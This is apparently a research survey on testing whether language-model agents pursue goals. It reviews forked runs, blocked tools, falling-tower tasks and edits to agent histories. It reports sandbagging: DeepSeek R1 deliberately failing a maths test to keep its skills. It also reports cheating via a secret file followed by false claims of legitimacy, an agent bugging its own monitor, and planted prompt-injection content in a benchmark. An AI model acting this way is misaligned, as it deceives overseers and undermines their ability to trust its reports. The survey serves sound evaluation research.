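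A researcher can remove an agent's reason for pursuing its end in two ways. One is to have the user withdraw the request. The other is to leave the request in place but have a tool result report that the company has retired the web service, so a passing check would be useless. If the mirror is unreachable in both arms, the agent also needs a new route to continue.

| What drives the agent | User withdraws the request | Request stands, but the company has retired the service |
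|---|---|---|
| Habit | Carries on with familiar steps | Carries on with familiar steps |
| The wording of the request | Stops | Finds another route |
| The user's purpose | Stops | Stops or asks the user |
| A passing check for its own sake | Finds another route | Finds another route |

If the user withdraws the request and the agent stops, that is only weak evidence against a goal, because an agent that had taken on the user's purpose would stop too, as would one that only follows the wording of its instructions. If the agent reads the withdrawal and still builds the package from source, that is much stronger evidence that it has a goal that doesn't depend on the request. Habit could also keep the agent going, but it would probably produce routine steps, such as trying one mirror after another.

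Results may be less clear-cut than the table. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) switched agents' goals in simulations where they managed a share portfolio. When models in the switching-only condition later stated a drifted goal, it was almost always a hybrid of the old and new goals, such as balancing profits against emissions. So scoring for the withdrawn-request arm needs a category for agents that stop some of the work and continue the rest.

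Schulz and Scheuber also propose a version that varies training. One copy of an agent would train briefly on a rewarded response, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The researcher would then make the outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. If long training produces habits, only the copy trained for longer should keep responding. Schulz and Scheuber warn that such simple tasks allow many solutions, so the strongest test would be to silence the network's internal pathway from the cue to the response. That requires a network whose habit component can be told apart from its goal-directed one.

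### Reading the reasoning, then changing the prompt

In 2026, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz applied similar logic to worrying behaviour. A coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it might be scheming or confused, and the two call for different fixes. In their approach, which they call model forensics, a researcher reads the model's written reasoning to generate hypotheses about why it acted, then changes the prompt or environment in a way that should affect behaviour under one hypothesis but not another. Because nobody knows the true motive, Singh and Kroiz look for agreement among several independent methods.

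Singh and Kroiz's most detailed case concerns Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. When Singh and Kroiz replaced the surveillance content with mundane material, it never disclosed any. They made each change before starting a fresh run, rather than restoring a saved state.

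| Change to the prompt or files | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Country changed from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Legal section added, stating that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Sentence about an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | About 3% |

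Ethical concern was the largest cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. With the surveillance content unchanged, disclosure ranged from 88% when the email was addressed to the company's board to 11% when it was addressed to landlords. Disclosure was also low for a reporter (29%) and a regulator (23%), although they could have acted on the ethical problem. Singh and Kroiz infer that the model was mainly protecting recipients who had money at stake.

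The model's own account would have given a different ranking. When the model had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection and legal compliance more often than ethics, even though removing the ethical content lowered disclosure far more than the edits aimed at those two concerns. The paper therefore uses written reasoning to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

In another case, Singh and Kroiz's method favoured obedience over self-preservation as the explanation. DeepSeek R1 deliberately failed a maths test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its skills. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. When they made the user's intention clearer, the rate fell to 4.2%.

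*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same protocol, covers six environments and reaches firmer conclusions about some motives than others. It attributes shortcuts taken by the model Kimi K2 Thinking to a preference for less effort. It finds no good evidence that the model believed it was defying the user, but because of confounds it can't confidently rule that out.

### Why one change at a time can mislead

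In the funding-email study, changing the country lowered disclosure by 6 points, which was not a significant difference. After Singh and Kroiz removed the ethical and legal triggers and a cue that the company was misleading investors, the same change lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%.

A simple model, which is not part of their study, shows how this can happen. Suppose that reason $i$ is enough to cause disclosure with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The overall rate and the fall from removing reason $k$ are then

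$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad \Delta_k = p_k \prod_{i \neq k}(1-p_i).$$

The fall is smaller when the other reasons are stronger. With most other reasons gone, the drop from 19% to 3% implies a $p_k$ of about 0.165 for the country. In the original setting, the other reasons produced disclosure in 59% of runs, so the model predicts a fall of $0.165 \times 0.41$, or about 7 points, close to the 6 observed. The model is less accurate when the cue about misleading investors remains, predicting a fall of 14 points when the observed fall was 5. The cue and the country apparently substituted for each other more than independent reasons would.

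At step 40 of the web-service run, the request, trained persistence and half-finished code may all push the agent in the same direction. Withdrawing the request might then change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the request had no influence. The researcher can address this by adding arms that combine changes, such as one that withdraws the request and also removes the agent's earlier plan from its history.

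A harmful step can also require several conditions at once. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in 62 of the 208 harmful runs they studied, where two or more edits each halved the harm by themselves. In another 42 runs, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats and no edit halved the harm. They describe these as cases where the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. But they tested edits one at a time, so some of these runs could instead have had several causes, each sufficient on its own.

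Some edits don't do what the researcher intended. In the maths test, Singh and Kroiz added a plain sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs, often after acknowledging the sentence and reasoning that it should fail anyway. In a different test, they recast a formal assessment as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but the new framing also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Researchers can spot such side effects by comparing the model's reasoning before and after an edit.

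### Whether context-sensitivity is itself the finding

One reader of this work objected that if small changes in context turn a behaviour on and off, there may be no stable motive to find. On this view, the context activates one of several patterns of reasoning, and researchers should ask which pattern it activated and how much disturbance would disrupt it.

Several results support the objection. In the guessing test, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading a file that contained the secret number. When Singh and Kroiz asked it later in the same conversation whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they asked it to judge the same conduct from the outside, it never said yes. Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs, but when they restarted it from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those 6, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. DeepSeek R1 also tended to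 stay consistent with a past that researchers had constructed. Wang and colleagues found that differences between their rebuilt accidents explained 75% of the variance in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%.

An agent with a goal should also be sensitive to context, because the best action depends on the situation. The two explanations differ in which changes should affect the agent. In Singh and Kroiz's funding-email study, disclosure varied with the recipient's financial stake, which a purpose could explain. For the web service, renaming files or rewording a log doesn't change the end or the available routes, so it should barely affect an agent pursuing a passing check. If such edits matter as much as blocking the mirror, the reader's account fits better.

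### When failure comes from a wrong belief

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a comparable test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal square on a grid shown to it in full as text. The researchers changed the grids before the runs started and used no forks. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to performance.

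The agent was indifferent to some irrelevant changes, but a useless key drew it off course. When the grid had a key but no door for it to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When one of two optimal paths had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

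The agent also made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls. It might have been pursuing the goal less consistently, or it might have been wrong about where things were. To investigate, the team trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The better type of probe correctly reconstructed the contents of about 70% of squares, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

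Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures reflect the agent's inaccurate picture of the world and don't show that it lacked a goal.

That percentage needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will sometimes favour the agent's move by luck. Overall, the agent's moves matched the reconstructed grid slightly less often than the real one (82.5% against about 87%), perhaps because the team had reduced a blurred estimate to a single position. The probes show that the information is present but not that the agent acts on it, and when the team altered the activations directly, the agent's choices changed only if they altered all layers at once.

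The argument still matters for forks. In the arm with the deleted database, an agent that carries on as before may not know of the loss. A matching arm can add a tool result that reports it. If the agent then rebuilds the database, it had lacked information. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, a warning about the hazard halved the harm in 53 of their 208 harmful runs, whether the warning came early or late. Lack of ability can also hide a goal, and Everitt and colleagues have proposed a measure of goal-directedness that adjusts for it.

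### Explanations that predict the next edit

An explanation suggested by written reasoning, probes or forks may still be wrong. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the effect of further edits. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 responses to a prompt, and a second model looks for an unexpected behaviour among them. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how the rate of that behaviour changes.

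In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. If the names were misleading the model, neutral names should prevent the error. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's activations helps an agent predict how likely a proposed edit to a transcript is to change the model's behaviour. None of three activation-reading tools improved on the agent's predictions from the transcript alone. On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence, and that most of the behaviours tested were simpler than those safety researchers usually investigate.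 Arghal and colleagues used different probes for a different purpose, but the result is a reason to follow probe analyses like theirs with an intervention.

CHIVE works mainly on prompts from ordinary conversations and doesn't restore an environment. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used it in the same way, on 4,000 conversation prompts with Qwen3.6-27B. Forked runs could still adopt CHIVE's standard. People who explain rerouting by a goal and people who explain it by a habit could each write down the rerouting rate they expect in every arm before the experiment runs.

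They would need a different threshold for success. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if its rate moves by at least 50 points and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. In the funding-email study, removing the ethical content lowered disclosure by 30 points, so that edit would be left out. An agent with several reasons to continue could produce many results in that range.

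### Where the two views part

People on both sides accept that agents reroute and that one successful reroute proves little. They also agree that a researcher learns more by changing the situation than by watching, and that a failure to reroute doesn't by itself show that the agent had no goal. Both views are compatible with the goal coming entirely from training.

People disagree about whether an end that comes from a request counts as the agent's goal. Someone who uses "goal" in a modest sense can count it, because the end still controls which steps the agent chooses. Someone who means a goal of the agent's own will want to see whether the agent still pursues the end after the request is withdrawn. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a user can cancel an end that depends on the request by sending a message.

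Researchers also disagree about how many different kinds of obstacle an agent must get past before one goal explains its behaviour better than a list of habits. A goal that holds across many task descriptions explains more than one that disappears when someone rewords a log, but researchers haven't agreed how much an agent's behaviour can vary with context before "goal" stops being the better description.

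## Blocking the route and undoing finished work

Both explanations of rerouting, a goal and trained persistence, predict that an agent will get around some obstacles, so it is more informative to test which obstacles stop the agent and what it does then. A researcher can close the route ahead, for example by making the package mirror unreachable, or destroy finished work, for example by deleting the database. Several groups have tested blocked routes on a large scale since 2025, but they changed live runs on simulated tools rather than restoring saved states. Their results show how often agents recover from a failure, but provide less evidence about whether an agent will drop a half-finished plan for a different one.

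### Kinds of obstacle

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks, such as finding out what happened to an order. Each task takes at least five tool calls, with earlier calls supplying information that later ones need. The agent can't see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it searches for tools by describing what it already knows or what it wants to find out. Before each run, the researchers chose some tools to block. Whenever a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent received a substitute.

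Suppose the blocked tool looks up a refund's status. In an explicit failure, the substitute returns an error message. In a silent failure, it returns a wrong value as if it had worked, such as a refund status of "tuna". A misleading substitute works properly but does a different job, such as looking up the order's status. Liu and colleagues could also block the shorter routes and leave only the longest one.

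All four have equivalents in the web-service example. The mirror could refuse connections, deliver a damaged package without an error, or offer a different package with a similar description. The researcher could also close every mirror, so that the agent has to build the package from source. After a refused connection, the agent only has to find another way, but after a damaged download it has to notice the damage first. If it doesn't, it won't look for another way, even if its goal is to make the check pass.

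In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time, left one route open, and varied only how the substitutes behaved. All four models in this comparison did worse with silent failures than with explicit errors or misleading tools.

The researchers found the reason in the logs. When they mixed the three kinds of substitute, agents fed the wrong value from a silent failure into a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. The figure was 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. No agent did this with an error message. Misleading tools caused little trouble. They made up at most 3% of the substitutes that any model called, and GPT-5.4 never called one. Even after an explicit error, some agents stayed on the route and kept searching for tools that would use the output the failed tool should have produced.

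Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar gap with a different design. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault (explicit or silent, and temporary or permanent). A temporary fault affects only the first call, so retrying is enough. The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

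ToolMaze injects the fault during the live run, when the agent calls a tool. If several tools could do the same job, ToolMaze applies the fault to whichever one the agent tries first, and the others keep working. If the blocked tool were chosen in advance, the agent might happen to take another route and never meet the obstacle.

With a prompt that warned of tool failures, agents recovered from 81.44% of explicit temporary faults and 38.12% of explicit permanent ones, averaged over the models. When the faults were silent, they recovered from about 27.7% of temporary faults and 17.6% of permanent ones. So many apparent failures to reroute happen because the agent doesn't notice the fault.

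An unannounced change can also hurt an agent's performance more than an announced one that alters the best plan further. *CostBench* (Jiayu Liu, Cheng Qian and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning benchmark, gives every tool a price and asks agents to find the cheapest sequence of calls. During live runs, the researchers sometimes banned a tool and told the agent, or changed the prices without telling it. Bans altered the cheapest route more than price changes did (0.538 against 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1). But GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points after a ban, compared with about 20 after a price change. In the hardest price-change setting, it found the cheapest route in 34.91% of tasks.

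Those scores don't measure whether the agent reached the end, because a completed trip at a slightly higher price counts as a miss. The lack of notice is also not the only factor. CostBench also removed some tools without notice, and the effect was inconsistent, perhaps because the agents had fewer routes left to compare.

### Making sure another route exists

If no other route exists, an agent's failure to reroute is not evidence about its goals, and stopping is the right response. The researcher therefore has to show that at least one other route is still open after the block.

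Simulated tools make this possible. For PlanBench-XL, a program lists the sequences of tool calls that lead from the information in the request to the answer, and the researchers choose blocks that leave at least one sequence intact. Zhu and colleagues first build a graph of tool calls, so they can list every valid route through it, and then have a language model turn the graph into an ordinary request. They discard the task if a second model can't reconstruct the graph from the request alone.

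The CostBench researchers also designed their tasks so that the goal stays reachable after every disruption. Each task is a chain of $N$ steps, with a basic tool for each step and a composite tool for every stretch of two or more consecutive steps. That gives $N(N+1)/2$ tools, or 15 for a five-step task, although the researchers exclude the one that would complete the whole task in a single call. One of their disruptions removes only composite tools, so the agent can always get past it by taking the steps one at a time.

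For other disruptions, we can work out how many blocks such a chain can withstand, though this count is separate from CostBench's own proof. An agent can complete a five-step task in two calls by splitting it after step 1, 2, 3 or 4. These four routes have no tool in common, so removing any three tools leaves at least one route open. Removing four can close them all, because only four tools start at step 1.

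The number of tools that can be safely removed shrinks as the run goes on. With $m$ steps left, there are $m$ routes that share no tool, one that finishes in a single call and $m-1$ that finish in two. Removing any $m-1$ tools therefore leaves a route open, but with one step left, only the single-call route remains, and removing its tool makes the task impossible. The researcher has to check for a surviving route from the state where the fork begins, even if the same block would have been harmless at the start of the run.

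Nobody can list every route for a real coding task, but the researcher only needs to show that one exists after the block. For the web service, the researcher can load the snapshot from step 40, apply the block, and work by hand until the acceptance check passes. The agent may find a route that the researcher never thought of, so the score should depend on the acceptance check, not on whether the agent's solution matches the researcher's.

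What the agent knows about its chances also matters. The PlanBench-XL prompt states that every task is solvable, whereas some ToolMaze tasks become impossible after a permanent fault. An agent that has been told a solution exists may keep going only because it believes what it was told.

### Scoring what the agent does next

An agent that is blocked may retry, try another route, stop, or carry on as though nothing had happened. A pass rate can't distinguish most of these responses, so the researcher needs the log as well as the final state. The outcomes for the unreachable mirror might be as follows.

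| Outcome | What the log shows | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only | More requests to the same mirror | Fails while the mirror is down |
| Reroute | The agent gets or replaces the package another way | Passes |
| Unfinished reroute | The agent starts on another way but doesn't complete it | Fails |
| Stop | No further attempts | Fails |
| Carry on regardless | Later steps that assume the package is there | Fails |

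The researcher should record separately whether the agent reports the block. An agent can build the package from source and tell the user that the mirror was down, or it can stop and claim success. When an obstacle is also a prohibition, such as an "access forbidden" error, the test measures whether the agent respects limits as well as whether it finds another route, so the researcher should score that test separately.

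Zhu and colleagues' main measure, the recovery rate, is the share of runs that recovered, out of those that met the fault. An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another route, or stopping when the task has become impossible. Combining these outcomes is reasonable for measuring reliability, but a test for goals has to separate them. The detailed results make this possible because some combinations of task and fault have only one correct response. The table gives recovery rates for explicit faults, with the prompt that warns of failures.

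| Correct response | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry (temporary fault, no other route) | 92.6% | 96.8% | 74.0% |
| Switch (permanent fault, direct substitute available) | 61.1% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| Switch (permanent fault, substitute is a chain of several tools) | 35.0% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Stop (permanent fault, no other route) | 25.8% | 44.8% | 20.8% |

All three models were more successful at retrying than at rerouting, and they rerouted much more often when the alternative was a direct substitute. They were also poor at stopping. In one ToolMaze example, a tool in the middle of a chain fails permanently, and the agent still calls the tools after it. Those calls can't serve the user's goal, which supports the view that the agent persists because of its training. The agent may also have failed to realise that there was no alternative.

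The prompt matters to the instruction-following explanation because it tells the agent that tools may fail and that different combinations may work, and instructs it to stop and report if nothing does. When Zhu and colleagues used a standard prompt without this advice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of correct stopping fell from 44.8% to 14.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of correct retrying fell from 92.6% to 43.8%. Switching to a direct substitute depended less on the advice, with rates falling from 72.6% to 68.1% for DeepSeek, from 70.5% to 69.2% for GLM and from 61.1% to 50.0% for Claude. DeepSeek and GLM therefore hardly needed to be told to try a substitute. All the models still had the user's request, however, so this is evidence only against the idea that rerouting needs a separate instruction.

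Agents that do reroute can be more or less efficient about it. Let $c$ be the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end of the task, and $c^*$ the smallest number that would have been enough. ToolMaze defines the cost of recovery as

$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}\,S,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that needs four calls and uses eight has a cost of 0.5, and one that fails has a cost of 1. When Zhu and colleagues average this over a set of runs, a run that never reached the fault counts as 0. A model that often fails before it gets to the obstacle will therefore look cheaper than it should. Forked runs are less exposed to this problem, because every continuation can start just before the block.

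Models also fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues sorted failed runs in PlanBench-XL by how they ended. With blocked tools, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failures by saying that it couldn't determine the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching a grounded answer in 85.1%. GPT-5.4's response was the most honest of these, although a route was always open and the models had been told so in the prompt.

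The pattern was similar when nothing was blocked. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching in 90.8% of its own. Whether a model gives up or keeps searching seems to be a fairly stable habit and not a response to the particular obstacle. These habits may explain why one agent stops at a block and another keeps searching, so we can't conclude that the second agent cares more about the end.

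### When only the long way is left

The hardest PlanBench-XL setting closes every route except the longest. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of tasks correctly with no blocks, about 30% with one route left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest. The other models in the comparison also did much worse in this setting.

These results don't show that the agents can't replan, because a long route is harder even for an agent that never had a shorter one. Even when Liu and colleagues blocked nothing, accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution got longer. Their blocks were also in place from the start of each run, so an agent might never have started on the blocked route. A fork would separate the difficulty of replanning from the difficulty of a long route. The researcher would let the agent commit to the short route, close it, and compare the result with fresh runs in which only the long route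 was ever open.

Giving up too early explains little of the drop. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times in a run. Most models gained less than 5 points. More searching would not have helped much either. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the agent's unproductive calls came after it had already found a tool that would have made progress. It often chose a tool it had found more recently instead.

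So the agents often had the means and opportunity to continue, and still went wrong. This looks more like poor judgement about the next step than a lack of persistence. It also fits a result from ToolMaze, where a tenfold increase in size among six open-weight models went with a gain of 17.85 points in completing tasks without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery.

Bang and colleagues, in *Lost in Recovery*, came closer to the forked design by rebuilding mid-run states, re-executing the steps that led to them. But their computer-use agents had reached those states through their own actions, so the results are more relevant to recovering from a bad position than to getting around a block placed by a researcher.

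### The tower that falls down

Undoing finished work instead tests whether the agent chooses to repeat work it has already shown it can do.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked a model to stack 15 simulated toy blocks into one tower. When the tower reached a preset height, it fell and scattered the blocks. The model could then stop or start again. The fall happened during a live run, and the researchers did not restore a saved state.

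Two of the published transcripts show the range of behaviour. A version of GPT-4 lost its tower at 5 blocks, wrote that the strong winds might make building one infeasible, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to finish, and rebuilt the tower to the full 15 blocks.

After the tower fell, the environment displayed a message that the wind had caused the fall and was making construction "very difficult". It also listed stopping among the available actions. The reason GPT-4 gave for stopping closely follows that message. A model that stops after reading it may have given up on the tower or may have taken the message as permission to stop.

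An agent that starts again by repeating the same steps has not found another route. Gemini began its second tower by picking up the same block as before, which an agent with only a tower-building routine would also have done. A researcher can learn more by combining the two interventions, which in the web-service example would mean deleting the database and disabling the command that created it. An agent that only repeats its routine will then fail, while one that is trying to pass the acceptance check has a reason to create the database another way.

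### Performance relative to ability

An agent may fail to rebuild its work because it doesn't try, or because it tries and can't. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness in a way that is meant to separate these, as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. With $\bar{R}$ for the agent's average score on a task, the measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{best}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}.$$

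Here $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average score of random choices, and $\bar{R}_{\text{best}}$ is the best average score that an agent with the same capabilities could reach. A value of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its capabilities, however limited they are, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated the agent's capabilities.

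Suppose, for illustration, that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the agent averages 16.5 cm, and an agent making full use of the same abilities would average 17 cm. Then

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{16.5-15}{17-15} = 0.75.$$

The difficult part is estimating the 17 cm. The model isn't given the blocks' heights and has to measure them. Each measurement is noisy, but the model can take any number of them. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model a separate task of only measuring one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks it measured as tallest, and stacks them. The average height of those towers is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate task.

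The team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with a system prompt telling it to "really go for it", but still not as well as its abilities allowed.

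Long histories make language models less reliable, but this did not fully explain the shortfall. The researchers had the Gemini models do the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation, with a history at least as long as in the full task. The models still generally did better than on the full task.

In another task, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers under the same disturbances. When they also had to work out which towers to build, they did no better than the other models and didn't fully use their building skill.

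Ranking the models by average tower height in the falling-tower test gives roughly the same order as the goal-directedness measure, except for the Gemini models. That agreement makes it more plausible that both tests measure a lasting trait. The models all date from April 2025 or earlier, well before GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the study is more useful for its method than for its ranking, which is weak evidence about current agents.

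Researchers could apply the same method to forks. If an agent fails to build the package from source after the mirror goes down, the researcher can load the same snapshot and make building the package the whole task. If the agent then succeeds, that would show it had the skill and didn't use it when it was needed. Another failure would mean that the original result is little evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

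If the agent doesn't see how the parts of a task fit together, a planning failure will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although in some tasks they needed a nudge to look beyond their first idea. Training may also have given a model competing aims, such as keeping its answers short. The measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so a high score could reflect either obedience or a goal of the agent's own.

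### Losses the agent hasn't noticed

Everitt and colleagues told the model that its tower had fallen. If a researcher instead deletes the web service's database without telling the agent, and the agent never rebuilds it, the agent may not have wanted to or may not have known the database was gone.

Comparing this arm with one in which a tool result reports the loss shows how much each contributes. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent notices a silent loss, and $r$ the probability that it rebuilds the database once it knows. The rebuilding rates in the two arms are then

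$$P_{\text{silent}} = q\,r, \qquad P_{\text{announced}} = r,$$

and dividing the first by the second gives $q$. If agents rebuild in 20% of silent continuations and 80% of announced ones, they notice a quarter of the silent losses and usually act on what they notice. If both rates are 20%, they notice the loss every time and mostly leave it alone. The silent arm looks the same in the two cases.

This calculation assumes that the announcement changes only what the agent knows. The agent could interpret a user message saying that the database has disappeared as a request to restore it, so a plain tool result is better. The announcement should not describe the repair as difficult or offer stopping as an option, as the falling-tower message did.

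Announcing the loss ensures that the agent knows about it in every continuation of that arm. Dropping the announced arm and counting only the silent continuations in which the agent discovered the loss would bias the result, because agents that check their work often are more likely to discover a loss and may also be more likely to repair it.

The same ambiguity affects tests that start with the damage already done. On ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark where coding agents inherit repositories containing earlier errors, the success rate falls from 58.9% to 36.5%. Such a drop can come both from errors the agents never noticed and from errors they noticed but couldn't fix. Giving some of the agents a list of the inherited errors would show how much comes from each.

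## Changing the history the agent sees

Telling an agent through a tool result that its database is gone already edits its history. A researcher can make larger edits too, such as correcting an old mistake, turning a failure message into a success message, or attributing the agent's own plan to someone else, and then let the run continue. Such edits can test whether an agent carries on because its history contains half-finished work, which blocking a mirror can't do by itself. But they also give the agent a false history, and it may react to the forgery instead of the intended change.

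### From reading a history to changing it

People who study agent failures often have a person or a language model read finished runs and label each one with a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a label can't separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They think anyone who claims that an agent acted because of something in its history should freeze the run at a working mid-run state, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and run the agent onward. They would also accept an estimate from a method validated against interventions of this kind.

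Few researchers restore a working mid-run state and continue the same agent from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that did this, and the other found three. Some methods define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but have a judge guess that step from the log.

A label recording where an agent met malicious content can be mistaken for the cause of its unsafe action. One safety benchmark plants such content either in responses from online services or in local material such as files. Service responses carried it in 84.9% of the runs that ended in unsafe actions, but the benchmark's designers had put it there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share doesn't show that agents trust services too readily. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour,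 Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is too wide to show whether the source of the content made any difference.

That paper doesn't carry out its proposal on a model-driven agent. Its other measurement concerns snapshots that look identical but continue differently. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp, with four other colleagues, have run two experiments similar to what the paper proposes.

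### Four kinds of edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort history edits into four kinds, which might look like this in the web-service run.

| Edit | Example at step 40 | What a change in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | A command that set the wrong port now appears with the right one | The recorded mistake was affecting later steps |
| Same words, another source | The agent's own plan appears as a message from the user | The agent treats its own words differently from other people's |
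| Inert history of equal length | Neutral filler replaces the agent's notes | The content of the notes mattered, not only their length |
| Injected error | The result for creating the database now reports a failure | The agent was relying on that result |

One experiment can cover a range from repaired histories to histories with injected errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, although letting a model think before answering reduced it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the test replayed the hundredth turn of a task under histories with chosen error rates. It had no environment to restore. A history full of failed downloads could therefore make a blocked agent's next step worse even if the agent's aim has not changed.

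Pakhomov and Nijkamp also count summaries as injections, because a scaffold often replaces a long history with a condensed one. They report that Min and colleagues used prefix re-execution to rebuild AppWorld runs at 590 points where this happened, then continued each run several times with the new summary and several times with a less condensed history. Min and colleagues did not measure whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

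Changing who seems to have said something can have a large effect on how a model responds to it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they added an identical copy of the false step as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. The copy raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the rise was significant in ten of twelve combinations of model and task.

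Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried placing the copy inside the model's own reasoning. This raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the false step 16.7% of the time with no copy, 40% with a copy in meaningless tags, and 70% with a copy in a system memory block. A little under half of the gain therefore came from setting the claim apart, and the rest from presenting it as a memory.

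The models often reached the right final answer either way, so the label mostly affected whether they named the mistake. Each combination had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct itself on them. Models that already caught most errors gained little. In the opposite test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it came from the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. If a researcher moves an agent's plan into a user message, the agent may therefore scrutinise the plan more closely, whatever the agent's goal is.

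### Filler that is really inert

Replacing part of a history with filler of equal length should show whether its content or its length matters, but the filler can also influence the agent. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated cooperation games and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. To separate content from length, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a rise from 6.9% to 97.4% for one model and smaller rises for weaker models.

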